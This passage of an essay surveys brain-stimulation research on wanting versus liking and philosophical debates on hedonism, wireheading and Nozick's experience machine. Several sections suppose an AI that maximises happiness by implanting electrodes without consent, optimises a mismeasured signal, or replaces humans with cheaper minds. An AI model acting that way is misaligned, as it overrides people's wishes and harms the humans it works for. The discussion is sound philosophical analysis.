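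The best-known claim about these animals is that they would keep pressing the lever until they starved to death. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested a milder version. They gave sixteen rats only half an hour a day to drink, during which the rats could press one lever for water or another for electrical brain stimulation. Later they did the same with food. Eight rats gave up most of their water, and later most of their food, for the stimulation. The other eight kept eating and drinking at a steady rate.

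All the rats that went without food, and none of the others, had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a set of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, or in one case in an area where its fibres come together. The rats that went without food had also pressed faster for current before the competition began, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the electrode site from that of the reward's strength.

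Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current took away the rats' hunger and thirst. They had recorded each rat's lever presses on magnetic tape. They then switched off the current lever and played the tape back, so that the rat got the same pulses in the same pattern without having to do anything. The rats ate and drank as much as usual, so they were still hungry and had been choosing the current over food.

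### Wanting and liking

Olds observed that at some of the sites where rats would work for current, the current also made them eat more, by almost 50% at one site. This casts some doubt on the idea that the rats were in ecstasy, because if the current felt like the satisfaction of a good meal, it should have reduced their appetite. Olds mentioned several possible explanations and didn't settle on one.

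Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has an explanation that most researchers in the field now accept in some form. He distinguishes "wanting", the pull a reward exerts on an animal, from "liking", the pleasure it gives when it comes. The two usually go together, but they depend on largely different brain systems, and an experimenter can change one without changing the other.

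Researchers measure wanting and liking separately. They measure wanting by how much an animal eats or how hard it works, and liking by its facial reactions, which they can film and count. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* explains that rats, monkeys and human babies all lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter.

Some of the evidence comes from studies of dopamine, a chemical messenger that newspapers often call the pleasure chemical. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve in a cage full of food unless someone feeds them, but their faces still show that they like sugar. *On the physiology of jouissance*, which reviews this work, adds that raising dopamine isn't enough to produce pleasurable feelings in people.

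Susana Peciña and Berridge separated the two in a different way. They injected a drug that acts like the brain's own opioids into many points in part of the rat nucleus accumbens, a forebrain structure that receives a lot of dopamine. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that in one spot of about a cubic millimetre, the drug tripled the number of liking reactions to sugar. In a spot of similar size further back, it reduced them, and everywhere else it left them unchanged. Yet wherever the drug was injected, even in the spot where it made the rats like sugar less, they ate between two and eight times as much as usual.

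Berridge calls the small areas that increase liking "hedonic hotspots". Researchers have found others in the ventral pallidum, which lies close to the accumbens, and in parts of the cortex. They seem to add pleasure to an existing sensation, such as sweetness. This added pleasure is the "gloss" in Muehlhauser and Helm's example of a machine that rebuilds people to enjoy lying on the ground. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge describes the liking circuit as small and fragile and the wanting circuit as large and robust. He suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

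More direct evidence about electrodes comes from a 1991 experiment. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the side of the hypothalamus in rats, at points where the current made them eat, and watched their faces as sugar solution ran into their mouths. The rats showed no more liking than before and, if anything, more disgust. Olds had found that rats usually pressed extremely fast for current at sites where it also made them eat more.

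Fast pressing is therefore poor evidence of great pleasure. A man with a mosquito bite may scratch it all evening and find it hard to stop, but nobody would measure his enjoyment by how much he scratches. The rats may have felt some pleasure, perhaps a lot at some sites, but we can't tell how much from their pressing.

Liking reactions are also an imperfect measure of pleasure. A rat's lip-licking is an outward sign, much like the smiles in Hibbard's plan, and Berridge puts "liking" in inverted commas partly because the reaction might occur without conscious feeling. The maps of hotspots come mostly from rodents. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* explains that scans of people show many regions that respond to pleasant things, but a region that responds to pleasure need not produce it.

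### What the wrong signal would produce

Suppose an engineer wants a machine to give rats as much pleasure as possible and measures their pleasure by how much they eat. The machine tries Peciña and Berridge's injections one after another. Every injection makes the rats eat more, including the one that makes sugar less pleasant. If the rats ate most after that injection, the machine would give it to all of them.

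An optimiser that measured human happiness by dopamine or lever presses would make the same mistake on a larger scale. It would look for the state in which people crave something as strongly as possible and never stop pursuing it. They might enjoy it very little, and the score would not show this. They would probably also resist anyone who tried to switch the device off, and an observer could easily take that resistance as a sign of happiness.

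If it maximised liking instead, it might produce a being that enjoys every moment but has no urge to do anything, even eat. A hedonist would say only the second optimiser had the right goal. But someone writing the definition in the 1960s would very likely have chosen the first, because pressing was then the standard evidence of pleasure.

### Patients at the button

Human cases do not settle how pleasant stimulation is, even though people can report what they feel. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes in patients' brains in the 1950s. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he described two patients who could stimulate themselves, and concluded that people will press a button at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". One patient kept pressing because it made him feel he was about to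 recall a memory, which he never managed to recall.

HedWeb's extract from *Physical Control of the Mind*, by the physiologist José Delgado, describes another button that frustrated its user. A man with narcolepsy carried a stimulator with a built-in counter for seventeen weeks and could use it on several points in his brain. He most often chose one in the septal region. He said it made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it.

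Heath's most notorious patient is known in the literature as B-19. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, describe him as a 24-year-old man who had been hospitalised repeatedly for suicidal depression and who also turned out to have epilepsy. They report that septal stimulation gave him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. He protested whenever they took the device away and begged to press it a few more times.

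As the title of their paper shows, Moan and Heath used these effects to try to make a gay man heterosexual. They hired a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory. They were treating his sexuality as an illness, and he could not freely refuse because he was suicidal and depended on them for his care.

The case is also weak scientific evidence. It concerns one man, and the people who described his pleasure hoped the treatment would work. Gizmodo questions whether he felt pleasure at all. Berridge has raised the same doubt, because the published reports say more about B-19's eagerness to press than about any enjoyment. Still, according to the paper, he did report pleasure, and it would be odd to assume he was entirely wrong.

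*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had put an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The electrode also gave her erotic sensations, which grew stronger when she turned up the stimulation but never led to orgasm. She kept using it even though it sometimes made her heart race abnormally.

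Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the rest of her history. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get more stimulation. She sometimes begged her family to limit her use of it, then soon demanded it back. In the last two years she had anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and did almost nothing. Portenoy's team concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

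Her pleas to her family are the most informative part of the case, because someone who is simply enjoying herself doesn't usually ask other people to stop her. They are what we would expect to see if she wanted the stimulation much more than she liked it. But she described the sensations as pleasant, so the case doesn't show wanting without liking.

The patient whom Synofzik kept at 3 volts differed in that his doctors controlled the current. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. At the higher voltage he described a feeling, not just an urge, so he is better evidence for pleasure than any of the rats. "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 paper by Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discusses his case. Nautilus presents the paper as a question of whether the doctor or the patient should set the level.

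They would judge each case by how the mood affects the person's life, because a slightly higher setting can turn a healthy good mood into hypomania, a state of overexcitement and poor judgement, and the setting at which this happens varies between patients. They found no convincing objection in principle to making healthy people happier with electrodes. Their practical objections were that brain surgery is dangerous and expensive, and that nobody knows whether healthy people would benefit.

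### Does the effect wear off?

Some of Olds's rats, which could press a lever to send current into their own brains, did not seem to tire of it. One responded to the current in the same way every day for eight months. Another pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. But this depended on where the electrode was. A rat with a septal electrode seemed to have had enough after 1,000 presses, because it pressed that many times whether it had the lever for one hour a day or all 24.

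*Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay that argues for abolishing suffering by biological means, cites the rats' tireless pressing as proof that pure pleasure never becomes boring. The essay mentions the difference between pleasure and desire but ignores it in the argument about boredom. Steady pressing shows that the rats' desire didn't fade, but their pleasure could have faded in the first week without changing how fast they pressed.

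The effects of opioids give some reason to expect that liking would fade. Nerve cells respond less to opioids after long exposure, and the hotspot in the accumbens works through opioids. Long-term heroin users often report enjoying the drug less and craving it more. Portenoy's patient may have been tampering with her stimulator because her enjoyment had faded too, though she may just have wanted more from the start.

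Psychologists also use the word "adaptation" more broadly, to mean that people get used to changes in their circumstances. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and two colleagues found that 22 lottery winners in Illinois were hardly happier than their neighbours. The sample was tiny, and later work has softened the conclusion. A much larger study of Swedish lottery players found that winners were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller. It seems that people do adapt to good fortune, but often only partly.

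None of this shows whether someone would adapt to pleasure from an electrode. Lottery winners get used to a new house partly because they come to expect it, and stimulating the pleasure system directly might bypass expectation. It might equally trigger whatever keeps that system within its normal range. To find out, researchers would have to try to keep a person's pleasure high for years and measure it separately from how much the person wanted the current.

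### People with a high baseline

A few people are very cheerful nearly all the time without any device. Psychiatrists call this a hyperthymic temperament. People with it are also energetic and confident, and many hold demanding jobs and have plenty of friends. Others are reckless, and some go on to develop bipolar disorder.

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, is an unusually well-studied example. Doctors became interested in her in her mid-sixties, when she needed almost no painkillers after an operation that is usually very painful. In 2019 researchers reported that she had two genetic variants, one common and one previously unknown, and linked them to her high level of anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She got the lowest possible scores on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She had also worked, married and brought up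 children.

Her condition also had drawbacks. She sometimes noticed that she had burned herself only when she smelled it, and she complained of a poor memory. One woman's case can't show that the variants caused her mood. But she and the steadier hyperthymic people do show that a lastingly high mood needn't destroy someone's ability to run their life, as electrical stimulation did for Portenoy's patient. Their mood has a high baseline but still rises and falls with events, so it is far from the fixed 10 of the island.

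### What doctors can do to mood now

Deep brain stimulation is the closest existing technology to the islanders' implants, and most research on its use for mood has involved people whose depression no other treatment had relieved. In one early trial, 12 of 20 patients had responded after six months. In another, which stimulated the nucleus accumbens, 5 of 10 had responded after a year. But everyone in these trials knew that they were getting treatment. When researchers later implanted electrodes in 90 patients and left a third of the devices switched off for six months, the patients receiving stimulation did no better than the others. American regulators had not approved the treatment for depression by the end of 2025.

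Schlaepfer's group in Bonn has tried stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, where Rossi and Stutz's rats had their electrodes. Six of the first seven patients improved. During the operation, the patients became more interested in the people and things around them, but they weren't euphoric. That fits the idea that this bundle has more to do with wanting than with liking, and stimulating it may be just what helps someone who has stopped wanting anything.

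Drugs have long been able to produce intense pleasure for a few hours, but lasting improvements in mood are much more modest. Ordinary antidepressants help some depressed people and do little for the mood of anyone else. Esketamine, a nasal spray related to the anaesthetic ketamine, can work within a day, but patients have to keep taking it. In June 2025 the company Compass Pathways announced that a single dose of psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, had lowered depression scores after six weeks by 3.6 points more than a placebo on a 60-point scale.

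An obvious way to reproduce Cameron's anandamide levels is with a drug that blocks the enzyme that breaks anandamide down. Companies had already been trying this. Several such drugs proved safe but did little for pain or mood. In 2016 another killed a healthy volunteer in a trial in Rennes and put others in hospital, probably because it also acted on other enzymes.

Changing mood through genes is further off still. Twin studies attribute about a third of the differences in people's well-being to genes, but that influence is spread across a very large number of variants with tiny effects. Even the best genetic scores predict very little about how happy any one person will be. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare liver disease by correcting a single faulty letter of his DNA. Low mood isn't caused by a single letter, and gene editors are much harder to get into the brain than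 into the liver.

Most of these treatments are meant to bring ill people back towards an ordinary mood. Nobody has published a trial in which a healthy person's mood stayed far above normal for even a year.

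## Would a world of directly produced pleasure be a good one?

Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make us happy. It puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains and keeps us on what the IEET commentary calls a permanent "bliss loop". Research on such electrodes suggests that people could easily end up craving the current and hardly enjoying it, which would clearly be a failure. It is harder to judge the outcome if the AI succeeds. Suppose the electrodes produce real pleasure, far stronger than anything people feel now, and it never fades, while machines feed everyone and look after the power supply.

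Most people who hear about this world feel that something has gone badly wrong. A hedonist can't easily agree, because everyone there has about as much pleasure as a human brain can experience.

### The argument, premise by premise

Critics turn the case into an argument against hedonism:

1. If hedonism is true, a life goes better the more pleasure it contains, after subtracting pain.
2. People on the bliss loop have more pleasure than they could get in any other life open to them.
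3. So if hedonism is true, people on the bliss loop have the best lives open to them.
4. But they don't.
5. So hedonism is false, and something besides pleasure makes lives go well.

Premise 1 only defines hedonism. A hedonist could dispute premise 2 by claiming that no electrode could match the pleasure of a long and happy marriage, but the case is imaginary, so the critic can stipulate that the electrode produces as much pleasure as the argument needs. That leaves premise 4, which nobody has derived from anything more certain. It is a judgement people make when they think about the case, so the dispute is about what they are reacting to and whether they should trust the reaction.

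The argument concerns how well lives go for the people living them. Someone might also think that the world of the bliss loop is bad because it no longer has music or science, even if everyone in it is as well off as possible. This is an objection to the utilitarian claim that only welfare makes an outcome good, and a hedonist about welfare could accept the objection. Philosophers usually avoid this complication by asking about a single life, often the reader's own.

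### Smart's electrode operator

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart discussed this kind of life long before Bostrom did, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams. He described Olds and Milner's rats and then "the voluptuary of the future", a bald man with electrodes sticking out of his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. Smart was a utilitarian, but when he asked whether all our ethical planning should lead to this, he answered "Surely not". He wanted to say that people were made for higher things, though he knew that evolution had not made them for any purpose.

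Followers of Bentham usually defend higher pleasures by their effects. Poetry may be no more enjoyable at the time than whisky, but it tends to lead to more pleasure later, for the reader and for other people, a quality Bentham called fecundity. Smart realised that this defence might not work against electrodes. A hedonist could object to them if their users lost interest in everything else, because the human race might die out. Smart therefore imagines a man who does his full share of work at the office or factory, then spends a few hours at home with his electrodes and suffers no ill effects. Eventually medicine and agriculture become so good that most people can spend most of their time this way. Smart concludes that a pure hedonist would have to call this a satisfactory society, and even the one we have been striving for.

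Smart is sure that the electrode operator is contented and enjoying himself, but less sure whether to call him happy. He suggests that we hesitate because we don't like the prospect of becoming like him, although we know we would be perfectly contented once we had started. He compares this to a trip in a cable car. When he bought his ticket he knew that he would soon wish he hadn't, but he would have been annoyed if someone had refused to sell him one. With the electrodes the order is reversed, since we would be annoyed to hear that we had to start tomorrow but delighted by the day after.

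Smart concludes that "happy" is partly a term of approval. We can't call someone happy if he is in constant pain, but to call him happy we must also be pleased at the idea of enjoying his state of mind ourselves. Two utilitarians could therefore know everything about the operator's brain and still disagree about whether he is happy. Smart regards this disagreement as a basic difference in attitude. If he is right, a programmer who told an AI to maximise happiness would have to decide whose approval counts.

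### Nozick's experience machine

Smart's operator gets sensations from his electrodes and little else. *The Experience Machine*, a passage in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagines much richer experiences. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years' worth. In the tank, you don't know that you are there. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside, and Nozick tells readers to ignore the question of who services the machines.

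Nozick expects you to refuse to plug into the experience machine for life. We want to do certain things, he says, and not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person. He thinks someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, so plugging in is "a kind of suicide". Finally, he objects that the machine would confine us to a world no deeper than people can construct.

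In 1989 Nozick made the question about his experience machine more precise. He asked whether life on the machine would be the best possible life, or tied for best, not just whether it would be better than a life of torture. A hedonist has to say that it would be, if the programme is pleasant enough. Nozick also asked readers who would plug in to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse, and whether they had changed their minds only because they already believed that only experience matters.

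The machine differs from the bliss loop in several ways, which suggests that people may dislike the two for different reasons.

| Case | Are people deceived about their lives? | Do they do anything? | Is every moment alike? | Did they agree to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's bliss loop | Not necessarily | No | Yes | No |
| Smart's electrode operator | No | Yes, at work | Nearly, at the switch | Yes |
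| Nozick's experience machine | Yes | No, but they think they do | No | Yes |

### Loss of contact with reality

A man on the bliss loop could know exactly where he was and who had put him there. He would have very little contact with the world, but he needn't believe anything false about it, so the worry about illusion hardly applies to him. It applies fully to a man Nozick describes in a later discussion, who is proud of his artistic success and his loving family. In fact, the critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few people would want this life for their own child, however good it felt. Part of what upsets us, though, is the cruelty of the people around him, so the case doesn't test our reaction to illusion alone.

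The philosopher Eden Lin has a version of the experience machine thought experiment, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) discuss, that compares two people whose lives feel exactly the same. One lives in the real world and the other in a machine, where nobody depends on him or cares about him. If the first has the better life, then how a life feels can't be all that matters. Nobody has to decide whether to plug in, so fear of the machine doesn't affect the answer.

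Weijers and Nicholls think it has a "freebie problem". Since the two lives feel the same, people lose no pleasure by choosing the real one, and they may take it as they would take a free umbrella, without judging that it will improve their lives. Their choice also doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for reality, and choosing reality over the bliss loop would mean giving up an enormous amount.

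### Loss of agency and achievement

Nozick tried to fix the experience machine's shortcomings by imagining two more machines. A transformation machine would make you into whatever sort of person you'd like to be, and a result machine would bring about in the world whatever you would have achieved. He thought people would still object, because the machines would be living our lives for us. But even if achievement matters, other things can easily outweigh it. A scientist who had spent her career looking for a malaria vaccine might well be sorry that a machine had produced it instead, but she would have to be very vain to want the vaccine delayed by a year so that she could find it herself.

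Agency can also survive in an unreal setting. If a machine supplied only the surroundings, as a computer game does, people could still make their own choices and meet one another. A woman who worked out a proof at a simulated desk would really have proved a theorem. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Nozick held that an illusion shared by everyone would still be objectionable, though perhaps less so. But users of his machine select their experiences in advance, and people may dislike it in large part because users would hardly ever make another decision.

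The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, thinks we reject permanent pleasure-giving electrodes because they would leave us with nothing to strive for. He argues that if we have something to strive for in a future F1, F1 must lack something. A future F2 that has this thing but is otherwise the same must be better, or the thing wasn't worth striving for. If F2 still lacks something worth striving for, there is a better future F3, and so on. The series may end with everyone lying in bed with electrodes in their heads, in which case no future would satisfy us. Häggström offers this only as a possible example of a deep contradiction in human values, and says there may be a way around it.

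Working towards a goal is probably valuable in itself. Someone doing a crossword wants the answers but doesn't want her husband to read them out, so a world where she already has them isn't obviously an improvement. When she finishes, she can start another. A commenter on Häggström's post suggests that the whole sequence of choosing a goal, running into unexpected trouble and getting through it may be what is good for us.

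### Sameness

Richard Kraut (2024) discusses "McTaggart's oyster", a creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. He examines the thesis that the oyster will have more well-being than the best human life if it lives long enough. A hedonist can reach this result by multiplying the intensity of pleasure by its duration. If a human being has eighty years of pleasure at an intensity of 1, an oyster whose pleasure has an intensity of 0.001 will overtake her after 80,000 years. Few people would choose to be the oyster, but we can't tell from this whether they are put off by the faintness of its pleasure or by its monotony.

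If a woman relived the best hour of her life for eighty years, with her memory wiped each time so that she never got bored, a hedonist would consider that life exactly as good as a varied one with the same total pleasure. The IEET commentary quotes Yudkowsky's version, in which an alien species shares nearly all our values but is much less prone to boredom. It might spend most of its computing power replaying a single peak experience with slightly different pixel colours, and Yudkowsky thinks almost everything of value would be gone.

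A hedonist can reply that we dread repetition because it usually bores us, and neither the woman nor the aliens are bored. That is a good answer to people who imagine hating the loop, but not to those who think the thousandth identical hour adds no value, however fresh it feels.

The order of experiences may matter as well as their variety. Nozick asks readers to compare a life that grows steadily happier with one that grows steadily less happy, where both contain the same total happiness. He thinks most people would prefer the first, and would even give up a little happiness to have it. Anyone who counts only the total has no reason to prefer either life.

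### Lack of consent

Bostrom's AI operates on people without asking them. We can remove that objection by supposing that everyone on Earth considers the matter carefully and asks for the electrodes. Loosemore insists on this distinction between forced and voluntary wireheading in a reply to a critic of his paper on the dopamine drip. He says that if a machine forced wireheading on people while they screamed in protest, there would be grounds for questioning its intelligence or sanity, but he accepts that voluntary wireheading raises serious, unanswered questions.

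If all our horror disappeared once everyone had volunteered, the case would be no objection to hedonism, because someone can believe that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well and also that nobody may force it on anyone else. Such a person couldn't be a strict utilitarian, who would object to force only when it lowers total welfare. But many people would still feel some horror. They would be sorry if their children volunteered, even if they thought the children had every right to.

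Smart's point about the prospect of becoming an electrode operator complicates the requirement for consent, because people would object beforehand and be perfectly contented afterwards. If consent given afterwards counted, an AI could operate on everyone first and get their enthusiastic approval the next day. The AI would therefore have to get consent in advance, from people it hasn't already altered. The same problem arises if it changes what people want without using electrodes.

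### Asking people whether they would plug in

Nozick assumed that nearly everyone would refuse his machine, and surveys broadly support him. According to *The Experience Machine* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers were against plugging in, as were 71% in Hindriks and Douven's *Nozick's experience machine* (2018). In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 77% said they wouldn't enter and 13% said they would.

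However, people may refuse to plug in for reasons that have little to do with reality. They tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in, which psychologists call status quo bias, and plugging in means abandoning a whole life. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine a stranger telling them that their entire life so far has been the product of an experience machine. "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was," the stranger says, in a passage quoted in *A response to experience machine* (2022). They can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to their real life. De Brigard varied what he told the students about that life.

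| What students heard about their real life | Would stay in the machine | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| It is not at all like the life they know | 59% | 41% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security jail | 87% | 13% |

If people refused to enter Nozick's machine because they wanted to live in the real world, a similar majority should have chosen to leave De Brigard's, where they imagine they are already inside. But 46% of De Brigard's students would stay even when they knew nothing about life outside, while 16% of people in Weijers's study were not against entering. De Brigard attributes the difference to status quo bias, and his 2025 chapter also mentions risk aversion.

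The two choices differ in other ways too. Nozick offers you the life of your dreams, whereas De Brigard's students would keep the life they already have, with its ordinary annoyances. They would also lose everyone they know if they left. Experiments by the philosopher Basil Smith suggest that this makes status quo bias look stronger than it is. A student who stays for her boyfriend isn't simply attached to whatever she has, though it is less clear what she is staying for if he is only part of the program.

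Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether. In his version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. He must now choose between them for good. Weijers asked participants to decide which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring any effect on other people, and 55% chose the machine.

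Hindriks and Douven still asked people what they would choose for themselves, but changed the technology. They offered some people an experience pill instead of a tank, and others a pill that would improve their overall functioning. About half would take the experience pill, which is more than would enter the machine, and a large majority would take the pill for better functioning. The tank and wires themselves evidently put people off. Most people also seem to have little objection to artificial improvement if it leaves them in touch with the world.

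Some philosophers dismiss such results on the grounds that students, unlike trained philosophers, haven't learned to set irrelevant details aside. Guido Löhr tested this defence in 2019 by asking philosophers about several versions of the machine, and reported evidence against it.

Status quo bias can explain much of the difference between refusing to enter a machine and agreeing to stay in one. But it can't explain why 54% of De Brigard's students chose to leave when they knew nothing about the life outside. Both the bias and hedonism favoured staying, since the machine existed to give them pleasure and reality might have been worse. Some may have been curious, but wanting to know what one's life is really like is close to what Nozick had in mind. Similarly, 45% of Weijers's participants preferred reality for Boris, who had no single status quo and had enjoyed himself much more in the machine.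 If most people were hedonists at heart, that figure should have been close to zero.

The prison version shows that most people won't accept a terrible life just because it is real, but Nozick never claimed that they would. Together, the experiments suggest that people care about reality to very different degrees, and that almost everyone will give it up for enough of something else. None of the experiments offered a bliss loop. Someone who would choose the machine for Boris, with its adventures and apparent friendships, might still be appalled by electrodes that provided only pleasure.

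### Why hedonists distrust the reaction

Even a unanimous survey would only show what people believe, and hedonists have several reasons to think the belief is mistaken. Smart asks us to imagine getting an electric shock in childhood every time we tasted cheese. We would grow up finding cheese disgusting because of the shocks, not because of anything about the cheese. He uses this to explain our reaction to a sadist who is alone in the universe and takes great delight in tortures he only imagines are happening. Real sadists do harm, so we have learned to hate the pleasure itself. Smart thinks a universe with this deluded sadist is better than an empty one, or one where the same man grieves over the imaginary tortures. The bliss loop may repel us for a similar reason, since most of the people we know of who gave up everything for a drug ended up badly off.

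The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp makes a comparable argument about achievement in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006). He suggests that our regard for accomplishment may come from the social practices of distant ancestors, who never reflected on whether accomplishment was good in itself. Hedonists can add that people who think only about their own pleasure tend to get less of it. A woman who cares about her garden for its own sake will probably enjoy it more than one who gardens in order to be happy. So even if pleasure is all that matters, we should expect people to care about gardens, friends and the truth, and to object when someone offers them pleasure alone. Matthew Silverstein similarly argues that we want contact with reality because it has usually led to happiness.

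Torbjörn Tännsjö, a philosopher who defends hedonistic utilitarianism, wants people to put their moral intuitions through "cognitive psychotherapy", which means learning as much as possible about where an intuition came from and seeing whether they still have it. Someone who recoils from the electrodes would have to study status quo bias, evolution and addiction, and then reconsider the case.

Hedonists also have a positive argument for their view. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that we can observe some basic moral facts, because when we feel pleasure or pain we are directly aware that pleasure is good and pain is bad. If she is right, hedonists can base their view on this awareness and not only on a reaction to an imaginary tank.

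These arguments weaken premise 4 but don't refute it. Someone can observe that pleasure is good without observing that nothing else is. Knowing where a belief came from doesn't make it false either, since our ancestors also had practical reasons to believe, correctly, that lions were dangerous. Suspicion about the origins of our beliefs applies to hedonism as well. Smart admitted that our approval of the general utilitarian principle may come from childhood conditioning as much as our feelings about particular cases do. He was inclined to correct those feelings by the principle, but he also felt some inclination to do the reverse, and he thought it possible that no ethical theory could satisfy all of anyone's attitudes.

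### Gradients of bliss

A hedonist can also deny that a world of engineered pleasure would resemble the bliss loop, as the British philosopher David Pearce does in BLTC's *Superhappiness*, a talk from 2008. He wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering and then raise the whole range of human moods, perhaps to heights nobody alive can imagine. But he calls wireheading "effective but indiscriminate", because it feels equally good whatever is happening. He instead proposes "gradients of bliss", in which people would always feel wonderful, but some things would feel better than others.

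Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a person's mood now varies between −10 and 10, and that anything below 0 is unpleasant. Pearce's proposal might raise the range to between 20 and 40. Her worst moments would then be better than her best ones are today, but her mood would still rise and fall with events. If she made a mistake at work, her mood might drop from 35 to 25, and she could learn from that as she now learns from embarrassment. Boredom would become merely less interesting than fascination. She could still prefer Beethoven to Brahms if she did before the change. Pearce says that if he fell under a bus, he would want his friends' well-being to go down, but he wouldn't want them to suffer.

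This deals with most of the complaints about the bliss loop. People in Pearce's world have friends and jobs, and their days vary. He thinks they would be in closer touch with reality than we are, because the happiest people today tend to have the fullest social lives, while depressed people withdraw. He also questions how much of what we enjoy was ever independent of our minds. The fact that grass isn't really green is no reason for someone who sees only shades of grey to refuse gene therapy for colour vision. Pearce concedes that mathematics is different, since a mathematician wants her theorem to be true as well as beautiful.

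Nobody knows whether a drop in bliss would work as a warning. Jo Cameron's burns show what can happen when pain doesn't warn someone of harm, and a fall from 35 to 25 might still feel too pleasant to make anyone take her hand off a stove. Pearce recognises other dangers, such as mania, in which people lose their judgement, and a serenity in which a whole civilisation stops developing. He would avoid the second by favouring kinds of well-being that go with curiosity and a taste for novelty, though he admits that these have pitfalls too.

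### Would a strict maximiser stop there?

Pearce's world is much easier to like than the bliss loop, so a utilitarian might hope that maximising pleasure would lead to it. That depends on what the variations in mood are for. If people's moods range between 20 and 40 and average 30, they have 10 units less pleasure on average than someone whose mood stays at 40, but the variation lets them notice when something is wrong. People permanently at 40 might walk into traffic or forget to eat, and then their pleasure would end.

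Let m be average pleasure with gradients, c the constant maximum, and T and S the lengths of life that go with them. Gradients produce more pleasure per person if

m × T > c × S

With m = 30 and c = 40, this means people with gradients must live more than a third longer than people at constant bliss. They might well if everyone has to look after themselves. But if machines do the cooking and stop the traffic, T and S will be about equal, and constant bliss produces more.

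Pearce also says wireheading is evolutionarily unstable, because people who do nothing but enjoy themselves will leave fewer descendants than people who still want children. That is a good reason to expect wireheads to remain a minority where people make their own choices, but having fewer children wouldn't limit their numbers if a powerful agent decided who was born.

Brains might be unable to sustain peak pleasure without some contrast, in which case the maximiser would have to provide ups and downs. But it would provide only as much contrast as raised total pleasure, and it would have no reason to connect the ups with anything good happening, since random dips would raise the total just as much.

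Pearce values his gradients for more than the pleasure they protect. He wants people to keep their insight and empathy, to become kinder, and to take the most pleasure in the activities they think most worthwhile. Those aims are attractive, but a strict hedonist values them only as means to pleasure and would drop them if better means were available. In an exchange about what goals to give a superintelligence, Pearce has also argued that a truly impartial agent would create the greatest possible density of supremely valuable experiences throughout the reachable universe. He distinguishes these experiences from mere pleasure, but an agent with that goal would still have to consider whether human beings are the most efficient way to produce them.

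## What happens when people can be mass-produced, replaced or removed?

The bliss loop and Pearce's gradients of bliss change how people feel without changing how many people there are. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog, Noahpinion, that when we apply utilitarianism in practice, we treat the number of humans as a given and ignore the stranger cases because they aren't real. He gives the example of taking a billion dollars from Elon Musk, who would hardly notice, and giving 10,000 working people $100,000 each. But if the same money could pay for new minds, maximising happiness might no longer favour the workers, since the new minds might gain far more welfare from it.

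### A thousand units of resources

Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of resources and can use them to make any of three kinds of life.

| Kind of life | Cost of each | Welfare of each | Number | Total welfare | Welfare per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich human lives | 10 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Modest human lives | 1 | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6 |
| Stripped-down minds | 0.01 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 |

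As on the island, the total is the agent's resources multiplied by w/c, so the ranking depends only on the last column. A stripped-down mind has a fiftieth of the welfare of a rich human life but takes only a thousandth of the resources.

Under the total rule, a world of stripped-down minds alone is better than any mixture of those minds and rich human lives. Giving up one rich human life frees 10 units of resources, enough for the agent to make 1,000 stripped-down minds, which replaces 50 units of welfare with 1,000. Replacing each further human life brings the same gain, unless the minds require more resources or become less happy as their numbers grow.

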